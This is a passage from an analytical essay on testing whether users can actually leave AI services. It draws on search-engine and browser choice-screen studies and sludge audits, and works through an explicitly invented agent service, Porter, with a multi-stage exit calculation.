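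The fourth group shows the effect of inattention. Two weeks after accepting the $10, its members still did 60% of their searches on Bing, and after two months they did 46% there. The table's figure is lower because it includes people who refused the offer. When the researchers asked those still using Bing why they had not switched back, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten or that switching back was too much effort.

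Subtracting the rows gives a rough estimate of each cause's effect. About 20 points, the difference between 2.5% and 22%, come from having tried Bing. Forgetting and effort account for perhaps another 18 points, the difference between 22% and 40%. The second figure is less reliable because the two groups used Bing for different periods and received different offers.

The few participants who used Bing at the start behaved differently. When the researchers asked them to choose, 14% switched to Google, and being paid to try Google first made no clear difference. They already knew what Google was like, and some had stayed with Bing only because it came with their browser.

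The participants were paid survey-takers using desktop computers, and were younger and better educated than Americans in general. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing and supplied some of the data, and another had consulted for Google in litigation. A search engine is easier to replace than an assistant that has stored a year of someone's work, so a paid trial of a rival assistant should begin by moving the user's chats and instructions to it.

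With that addition, the design would suit AI services. Many people use one assistant for everything, and a trial would show whether they have good reason to. Mozilla could pay a sample of users to browse without AI for two weeks and then ask whether they want it back. It could also pay people who turned AI off without trying it to browse with it for two weeks, and then ask whether they want to keep it.

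### Choice screens in Europe

A choice screen requires people to pick a product before continuing, so it applies something like Allcott and colleagues' second treatment to a whole country. After a European competition case, Google had to show a screen for choosing a search engine to people setting up new Android phones in the European Economic Area. At first, rival search engines had to bid in an auction for a place on the screen, but later they could appear for free.

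Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that the changes in the European Economic Area reduced Google's share of searches by less than one percentage point, while those in Russia and Turkey reduced it by more than ten. They attribute the gap to differences between the markets and in the design of the measures, including how many users each measure reached. Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, argues that people have wrongly used these results as evidence that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share. The Turkish measure did not force users to choose.

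Browser choice screens seem to have done much better. The Digital Markets Act has required them on iPhones and Android phones since March 2024. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues estimated how many people would have used Firefox without the requirement, using a difference-in-differences design like the one in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Starting 15 months after the rule began, Firefox use was 113% higher than that estimate on Apple's devices and 12% higher on Android.

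The Firefox figures are percentages of Firefox's own use, while the search figures are percentage points of the whole market. If 1% of iPhone users had Firefox, a rise of 113% would bring that share to about 2.1%, a gain of just over one percentage point. The two studies' results may therefore differ much less than their headline numbers do.

The timing of the screen probably matters. iPhone users see it when they first open Safari, Apple's browser, while Android users mostly see it when they set up or reset a phone, according to ITdaily's *Firefox gains millions of users thanks to European DMA regulations*. Someone who keeps an Android phone for four years may not see the screen during that time. OSnews gives another reason for the difference. Firefox already had many more users on Android, so the same number of new users is a smaller percentage increase.

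Anyone with an iPhone could have installed Firefox before 2024. Many more people did so once they saw a screen with a choice of browsers, which means that some had stayed with Safari out of habit or because they had never thought about browsers. But most people who saw the screen did not pick Firefox, and their choice doesn't show whether they knew enough about it to judge. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share in the United States. They estimate that Google's share would fall by 15 points if Bing were the default for a while and people saw the screen after using it. A provider of AI features could similarly let new users work without them for a month before asking whether they want them.

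### Taking the service away for a while

None of these methods shows how people would manage without any AI service. Researchers can study this through temporary deactivation, paying volunteers to give up a service for a fixed period. In the TikTok and Instagram study described in an earlier section, researchers offered students such a break to learn whether other people's use was keeping them on the apps. For an AI service, it would be most useful to compare how people value it before and after the break.

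The researchers ask every volunteer for the lowest payment they would accept to go without their assistant for two weeks. They then make a random offer to some of them, and anyone who asked for less than the offer gets the money and stops using the assistant. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because the offer doesn't depend on the answer. For comparison, the researchers randomly tell half of those who would have qualified to carry on as usual. After two weeks, they ask both groups how much they would want to go without the assistant for the next two weeks.

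Suppose both groups ask for an average of $30 at the start. Afterwards, those who stopped ask for $18 and those who carried on ask for $29. These invented figures would mean that the break lowered the assistant's value to its users by $11. Those who stopped had expected to miss it more than they did, so their earlier reluctance to leave came partly from a mistake. If they asked for $45 after the break instead, they would have discovered how much they relied on the assistant.

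People's behavior once they are free to return is better evidence than what they say. The researchers should record how many have gone back to the assistant a month later and how much they use it. They should also check whether volunteers used a different chatbot during the break, because that would make the study a test of switching. People who accept a modest payment are probably less attached than those who refuse, so the results don't apply to the heaviest users. Two weeks may be long enough to break a habit but too short to relearn a skill. Studying an outage avoids the bias of relying on volunteers, but outages usually end before anyone has adjusted.

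### Liking what one cannot leave

People may come to like a service because they can't leave it, or to think less of the alternatives, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call these adapted preferences. They are a problem for every method above, since a user whose preferences have adapted will renew when her card expires and choose the same service on a choice screen. Okin's objection about acquiescence, described in the first section, is similar.

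Adaptation in the fox's sense happens only when the obstacle itself changes someone's opinion. Ordinary familiarity is easy to mistake for it. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 57% of the people who chose to stay with Bing said they had got accustomed to it. Their preferences had changed through use, but they could have gone back to Google in a minute. The Google users' low opinion of Bing before the trial isn't evidence of adaptation either, because they too could have switched.

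Researchers can test whether a difficult cancellation process influences customers' opinions of a service. A provider that plans to shorten its process could first shorten it for a random half of its customers and tell both halves how to cancel. Three months later, researchers would ask everyone in both halves to rate the service and its rivals. If the customers who still face the difficult process rate the service higher and its rivals lower, even though the service is the same for both halves, the process has probably influenced their opinions.

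The survey has to include people who have left. Otherwise the half with the easy exit will look happier simply because its least satisfied members are gone. The test might also miss adaptation that took years to develop, because preferences may be slow to change back after an obstacle disappears.

Without such a test, adaptation has the same weakness as preference inversion in the previous section, and an evaluator shouldn't use it to explain away users' satisfaction. Olsaretti's example of Wendy, who is content behind her fence, is a better guide. An evaluator can accept that users are satisfied, as Wendy is, and still report any barriers to leaving.

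### Which observation supports which explanation

Several explanations can be true of the same service, because its users differ. The table lists the result that would support each one.

| Why few people leave | Observation that would support it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| They are content | They keep the service when asked to choose, and again after a paid trial of the alternative | Provider or outsider |
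| There is little to object to | Most users rarely encounter the feature, and those who encounter it often are more likely to turn it off | Provider, from usage records |
| They don't know about the exit | Telling a random group about it raises their exit rate | Provider; an outsider with volunteers |
| They forget or put it off | Exits jump when a card expires or when users have to confirm that they want to stay | Provider; an outsider with payment data |
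| Leaving takes too much effort | More people finish leaving when the process is shorter | Provider; an outsider by watching testers |
| They underestimate the alternative | A request to choose changes little, but a paid trial changes a lot | Provider or outsider |
| They overestimate how much they would miss it | They ask for less money to go without it after a break | Provider or outsider |
| Their preferences have adapted | People with a difficult exit rate the same service higher and its rivals lower, counting those who left | Provider |

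A provider can run most of these tests more cheaply and on far more people. Mozilla, for example, could randomly divide a sample of Firefox users into three groups. The first would get no message, the second a notice with a link to the AI switch, and the third a question they had to answer before continuing, with equally prominent buttons for keeping AI and turning it off. Suppose 1%, 4% and 12% turned everything off. The notice would have added 3 percentage points, from people who hadn't known about the switch or needed a reminder. The compulsory question would have added another 8, mostly from people who wouldn't have read the notice or acted on it. The other 88% would have kept at least some AI after being asked. The question would need careful wording, since asking about turning AI off could seem like advice to do so.

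Only the provider can change the product for a random half of its users, but an outsider can recruit volunteers, pay them to try an alternative and, with their permission, record what they do, as Allcott and colleagues did. Outsiders can also use events that the provider doesn't control, such as expiring payment cards or a law that applies in one country but not its neighbour. Outsiders' samples will be smaller than the provider's and will include more people who like taking part in studies. But a provider may choose not to publish a result showing that its customers would rather leave, so an evaluator who relies on the provider's tests should ask for the plan before the test begins and for every group's results afterwards.

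## Combining the tests into a verdict

Services usually do well on some tests and badly on others, so the results alone don't settle whether users can leave. To reach a verdict, an evaluator has to specify one exit and one group of users.

### Why the results multiply

Suppose 500 people want to turn off a feature. Of these, 200 (40%) know that they can, 120 of the 200 (60%) find the switch, and 84 of the 120 (70%) finish the procedure. The change takes effect for 80 of the 84 (95%). The share who get out is

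0.40 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.16

The four percentages average 66%, even though the exit fails for more than four in five people. In an average, a strong result can make up for a weak one, but a switch that nearly always works doesn't help the 300 people who have never heard of it.

Public health has used this kind of calculation since 1978, when Tanahashi argued that health services should count the people who receive good care, not just those they reach. *A continuous quality improvement strategy to strengthen screening practices* lists the model's five stages: availability, accessibility, acceptability, contact and effectiveness. These stages resemble the five conditions for a live exit. Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2015) applied a version of the model in Tanzania in *Identifying implementation bottlenecks for maternal and newborn health interventions in rural districts*. In one district,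 99% of pregnant women attended a clinic at least once, but only 12% were effectively screened for syphilis. Many clinics had no tests in stock, and many women at clinics with tests reported no result.

The chain also helps in deciding what to fix. Telling all 500 people about the switch would raise the total from 16% to 40%, if the newly informed did as well at the later stages as the 200 who already knew. They would probably do somewhat worse, because people who are good with settings are more likely to have known already. Making the switch work every time would add less than one percentage point.

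Baker and colleagues looked for the stage that lost the most people. This method can make early stages look worse than they are, because more people reach them. In a South African study, *Uptake of Home-Based HIV Testing, Linkage to Care, and Community Attitudes*, 69% of people with HIV had a diagnosis, 70% of those had received care, and 71% of those had the virus under control, which is 34% of everyone with HIV. Each stage lost a similar share of the people who reached it, but the first lost 1,227 people and the last lost 555. Evaluators should report the percentage at each stage as well as the number lost.

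Multiplying the percentages gives the right answer only if each one describes the people who passed the stage before. If an evaluator instead tests each stage on a separate sample of all users, they can't tell how much the groups who pass each stage overlap. With the percentages above, the true total could be anywhere from zero to 40%. The calculation also counts only one attempt, although someone who gives up in May may succeed in June. It covers only people who want to leave, so the evaluator has to find them first.

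### An invented service with three exits

Porter is an invented agentic service, as are all the figures about it. It answers mail, makes bookings and pays suppliers for self-employed customers, including the gardener, for £18 a month. By default it pays any bill under £200 without asking. It resembles the shopping and finance agent in a case study from the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), and it has the safeguards suggested there, such as confirmation of high-risk actions, detailed logs and human oversight.

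The evaluator tests three exits: turning off automatic payments, moving to a rival agent, and doing the work without AI. Before testing, the evaluator decides to call an exit "live" for a group if at least 75% of those who want to take it complete every stage, "nominal" if fewer do, and "undecided" if the margin of error includes 75%. All participants have used Porter for at least six months and want to take the exit they are testing. The evaluator recruits extra customers who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud for blind people, because an ordinary sample would contain very few.

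| People remaining after each stage | Turn off payments | Switch to a rival | Switch, with a screen reader | Work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 500 | 400 | 40 | 30 |
| Knew of the exit | 200 | 392 | 39 | 30 |
| Found what they needed | 120 | 384 | 38 | 27 |
| Finished the procedure | 84 | 372 | 20 | 27 |
| Found that it took effect | 80 | 356 | 19 | 27 |
| Could bear the cost | 80 | 332 | 18 | 24 |
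| Had an acceptable alternative | 80 | 320 | 17 | 21 |
| Share who got through | 16% | 80% | 43% | 70% |
| Verdict | Nominal | Live | Nominal | Undecided |

The exit in the earlier calculation is Porter's opt-out from automatic payments. Most customers didn't know that they could make Porter ask before paying. Many who knew looked for the switch under "Payments", but it is under "Agent autonomy", and the page after it has "Keep automatic payments" already selected. The easiest fix is to add a link to the message that Porter already sends after each payment. Customers would learn about the switch from the link, which would take them to it and skip the misleading page. If 90% noticed the link, 98% of those reached the switch, 95% of those finished, and the change took effect as often as before, the opt-out would work for 80%.

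Most customers can really switch to a rival, because Porter exports bookings, prices and customer notes in a format that two competitors accept. The estimated share of customers who can switch has a margin of error of 4 percentage points. Screen-reader users have this option in name only. Of the 40 screen-reader users, 38 found the export page, but 18 of those could not get past a picture puzzle meant to block automated programs. If Porter emailed them a code instead, and they then did as well as the other 20, about 32 of the 40 would get through.

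To test working without AI, 30 customers did their own mail, bookings and payments for two weeks. Three could not work out which jobs Porter had left open, three could not spare the time, and three missed a booking or a bill. The other 21, or 70%, passed, but the margin of error with so few people is 16 points, so the true figure could be above or below 75%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take over 300 volunteers. Before anyone pays for a bigger trial, Porter should add a one-page handover sheet listing coming visits, unanswered customers and unpaid bills. This would be much cheaper, and would help the customers who could not work out which jobs were open, whatever the verdict.

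### Setting the threshold

Someone could reasonably object to the 75%. A target for each stage is easier to agree on, but it can allow more failure than it seems to. The United Nations' HIV targets for 2020 were 90% at each of three stages, or 73% of all people with HIV, according to *The HIV Care Cascade from HIV diagnosis to viral suppression*. With five conditions and 90% at each, only 59% of people would get out. For 80% to get out, each condition would have to hold for about 96%.

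The threshold should also depend on what happens to those who fail. A threshold of 75% is lenient for an agent that spends a customer's money every week, but it may be strict for a move that people make once in several years and can try again. The evaluator should publish the threshold before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

Another approach is to compare similar services. New South Wales has begun to do this in its audits of public services, according to the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*. Comparison shows what is achievable, but it sets a low standard if most services in an industry are hard to leave. Mills, Whittle and colleagues (2023), in *Dark patterns and sludge audits*, counted the clicks needed to join and leave 14 online services, including Facebook, Netflix and Spotify. Eight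 took more clicks to leave than to join, so a service could be typical of the group and still make leaving harder than joining.

### The average user and the worst placed

An average can hide a group that is doing badly, as well as a weak stage. In *HIV epidemic and cascade of care*, a survey of Ugandan fishing communities, 73% of people with HIV had the virus under control, but among those aged 15 to 24 the figure was 15 out of 33, or 45%. Because that group was so small, the true figure could be as low as 29% or as high as 63%. To draw a definite conclusion about a small group, an evaluator has to recruit more of its members than a random sample would contain.

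A workable compromise is to test each group whose difficulties the provider could have foreseen, including disabled, older and poorer customers, and to call an exit live without qualification only if it is live for all of them. A provider judged only on its average result would have little reason to replace Porter's puzzle, since if 2% of Porter's customers use screen readers, the change would improve that result by less than one percentage point. But if the test were the worst-placed individual, every exit would be nominal, because someone, perhaps in hospital, will always be unable to use it. Under the compromise, Porter's provider can't advertise that its customers are free to switch until it has replaced the puzzle.

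It is better to set separate limits for the hours and the cash that a move takes, with the cash limit as a share of income. If an evaluator instead values time at what people earn, a six-hour move counts as $150 for a translator on $25 an hour but only $72 for a cleaner on $12 an hour, even though the cleaner may find it harder to spare the six hours.

### When the service is simply better

Suppose Porter saves the gardener five hours a week and the best rival saves four. She would lose an hour a week by switching, but Porter's provider doesn't owe her a competitor as good as Porter. As Kukathas's remark about wages implies, the evaluator shouldn't count that lost hour as a barrier to leaving, provided the rival does the job adequately.

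The evaluator can ask whether the provider could remove an obstacle to leaving without making its service worse. The provider could export her price list, so the time she spends retyping it counts. What Porter has learned about her customers is harder to classify, because it is part of what makes Porter good. But the provider could still export the facts, such as who pays late and who has a dog, even if it couldn't export Porter's ability to use them, so the evaluator should count the time needed to replace those facts.

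If every rival falls so far behind that switching would ruin the gardener's season, she has no acceptable alternative, even though Porter's provider has done nothing wrong. She can then switch to a rival only in name, and the report should identify the cause as a lack of competition, which no redesign of Porter's menus would fix.

### When to test again

A verdict applies only to the version that the evaluator tested. If a provider makes an average of two changes a year that affect an exit, at unpredictable times, the chance that it has made none is 61% after three months and 14% after a year. Walking through the exits takes an afternoon, so an evaluator can repeat it every three months and after any major update, price rise or change of terms. The evaluator could repeat the trials with volunteers once a year.

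Opt-outs from data uses need to be checked regularly even if the page never changes, because a company may start sharing the data again. Sherman and Kraczon recommend that companies periodically audit whether they are selling or disclosing the data of people who opted out.

### Friction that protects users

Some friction protects users, as Sunstein accepted when he proposed sludge audits. An evaluator who penalised every extra step would push providers to remove this protective friction.

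One reply is to compare each check with what the provider requires for equally risky actions that it wants people to take. If anyone holding the gardener's phone can have Porter pay a £190 bill, Porter can't plausibly justify asking for a passport before it stops paying bills. Identity checks are a common excuse. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) used an AI agent to examine how data brokers handle Californians' requests to see their own data. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, they reported unreasonable barriers, such as demands for government ID or biometric checks, at about half of the sites where the agent could complete the review.

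Providers can also separate stopping from deleting. Mills and colleagues found that TikTok, Instagram and Twitter delete an account only after a cooling-off period. For Porter, such a delay would be sensible for the customer's records, which should stay recoverable for 30 days. It would be dangerous for the agent, which should stop and lose its access at once.

These replies don't settle every case. Deletion is permanent, while a £190 payment can usually be reversed, so a stricter check on deletion may be fair. Only the provider knows how much fraud the check prevents. But providers can also abuse delays. Mills and colleagues cite research on gambling firms that processed deposits faster than withdrawals. An evaluator without the fraud figures should ask the provider for them and list the check as unproven.

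### Firms that design for the test

Once a measure affects a company's reputation, the company will try to improve its score, and click counts are especially easy to improve without helping anyone. Twitter and LinkedIn did well in Mills and colleagues' audit largely because they made people enter a lot of information to join. eBay did badly partly because it lets people join with few details and asks for the rest later, even from people who only want to delete their account.

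The paper suggests capping the number of clicks needed to leave, so that a provider can no longer justify a tedious exit by pointing to a tedious sign-up. Counting the users who manage to leave is a better remedy, because a provider can hardly raise that number without letting more users leave. The evaluator should also vary the tasks and keep those for the next round secret.

A determined provider could still cheat by showing an easier exit to accounts that look like a tester's because they are new and have little history. Even without cheating, services that adapt to their users may treat new and old accounts differently, as Mills and colleagues acknowledge. Using volunteers with long-established accounts solves much of this problem, but they are harder to recruit and have real data to lose. Providers may also repair only the exits on the evaluator's list, which is a reason to redo the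 inventory for each evaluation.

### Prices and investment

Providers offer new customers bargains because they expect to earn the money back later, as earlier sections described. If customers can leave easily, the bargains will shrink, and providers may also invest less. Suppose Porter's provider spends £60 setting up each new customer and earns £10 a month after other costs, so it breaks even after six months. If easier exits cut the average stay from twelve months to five, it loses an average of £10 per customer and may respond by spending less on setup.

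The provider can recover the money honestly by charging for setup or offering a lower price in return for a minimum term, with the terms stated clearly at the start. Customers can compare a £30 setup fee with a rival's price, which they can't do with a cancellation page they have never seen. The evaluator would count the rest of a minimum term as part of the cost of leaving.

This reply is weaker for people who can't pay in advance. A new sole trader may be able to afford only a cheap first year that the provider finances by making it hard to leave. Easy exit also lets customers leave during a bad month that the provider could have put right, which is why Hirschman valued loyalty. Nobody knows how large these effects would be for AI services. A provider that raises this objection could make leaving easier for a random half of its customers and publish the effect on how long they stay. The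 effect on prices would be harder to see, since it would appear only once leaving was easier for everyone.

### What existing audit tools leave out

Governments and regulators already have tools that cover part of this work:

| Tool | What it examines | What it omits for agents |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales's sludge audit | Time and cost of a process, with ratings of each step | Whether anything keeps running after the last step |
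| OECD's principles for sludge audits | Psychological costs, different users' routes, effects on disadvantaged groups | Permissions in other companies' accounts |
| Mills and colleagues' audit | Clicks in and out, with a map of detours and dead ends | Half-finished tasks and standing payments |
| CMA's guidance on AI agents | Training, monitoring and correcting a business's agents | Tests for halting a task, withdrawing access or moving memory |

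Sludge audits have worked well on ordinary paperwork. After one audit, clearer letters to builders applying for a licence reduced follow-up enquiries by 32%, according to the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*. Changes to a scheme for free trees cut the time customers needed by 73%, a saving worth A$213 an order. But in both cases the agency wanted people to complete the process. A company whose customers are trying to leave has less reason to act on what an audit finds.

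The OECD's *Fixing frictions*, which draws on audits by 16 governments, is most useful for its list of psychological costs. People spend effort on searching, deciding and understanding requirements, and they may feel stress or stigma. A click count misses all of this. The OECD also advises auditors to map the different routes people take, since few go straight from start to finish. In *Measuring Administrative Friction*, Atzori (2025) argues that existing audit models are vague and hard to apply, which matters more when the auditor and the company disagree.

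The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) makes a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee. It tells businesses to respect customers' cancellation rights, keep a person checking the agent's decisions, and correct faults quickly, especially when vulnerable customers are involved. It mainly covers agents that businesses use to serve their customers. People with their own agents also need to know that an agent will stop when they tell it to. *Agentic AI and consumers* is more relevant to them. It warns that people may be unable to move an agent's memory to another provider, and that they may become unable to notice its mistakes unless it has clear boundaries and a way to override it. But it gives no test for either problem. Porter has the safeguards in that paper's case study, but its payment opt-out still fails 84% of the people who want it.

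### Who should do the testing

The provider can run most of the tests more cheaply than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

In June 2025 India's consumer protection authority told online platforms to audit themselves for dark patterns within three months and declare the result. After internal or outside audits, twenty-six declared that they had none, and the authority called the declarations "exemplary", according to the Free Press Journal's *26 e-commerce platforms declare full compliance with dark pattern rules*. LocalCircles (2025), an Indian consumer platform, then examined the same 26 using complaints, AI detection and manual checks. It reported dark patterns on 21, including 11 that showed fees only late in the purchase. IAPP's *India's CCPA guidelines on dark patterns* points out that the instruction mentioned no penalties and no way of checking the audits.

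LocalCircles thinks platforms do not understand well enough what counts as a hidden fee, so the companies may not have been lying. It looked for the 13 dark patterns that the authority had defined, plus one more, and reported at least one on 97% of more than 300 platforms. A company's declaration is weak evidence if the company interprets the definitions, runs the test and reports only the conclusion.

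Regulators can demand internal records, but they have few staff for the number of services. *Beyond the Checkbox* describes them as relying on a few prominent cases to warn everyone else. Mills and colleagues suggest starting with an outside audit and using it to build a case for a deeper internal one. In the later article *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits*, Mills (2024) proposes that regulators set broad principles and use behavioural audits to support them.

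AI agents could make outside audits much cheaper. Sun and colleagues built one that tried to review 456 data brokers' sites and completed 81% of the reviews. On a sample that people had also examined, it was right 87% of the time about whether a given dark pattern was present. It detected 91% of cases of added steps but only 40.5% of cases of hidden information. Success rates multiply for auditors too, so if the agent completes 81% of reviews and detects 40.5% of the hidden information in those, it finds about a third of it overall. People still need to look for hidden information, because it was among the most effective tactics in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments. The agent also stopped before submitting any request, so its results don't show whether a request would have worked.

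Human auditors need checking as well. Two of Sun and colleagues' annotators at first agreed only moderately on which patterns were present, and substantially after discussing their differences. Mills and colleagues' two auditors needed 9 and 24 clicks to delete a Facebook account, and 19 and 9 to delete a Spotify one. Both had kept returning to the same pages while looking for the right one. The audits were seven months apart, so changes to the sites may explain some of the difference. Even so, no provider should pass or fail based on one person's count.

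Users have years of data and real money at stake, so they can find faults that testers miss. Their complaints help testers decide where to look, but they can't show how common a fault is, and people who never found an exit won't complain about it.

For an agent that handles payments, it is most dependable to have the provider run the frequent tests and give its records to an independent monitor, who repeats some of the tests with customers the monitor chooses. The provider can pay for this, as Amazon must pay for a supervisor of its Prime refunds, but a regulator should appoint the monitor and set the thresholds. The monitor also needs the right to publish verdicts the provider dislikes. A small company with a simple chatbot hardly needs all this and could instead publish its inventory, a screen recording of each exit and the share of testers who got out, so that anyone who doubts the result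 can repeat the test.
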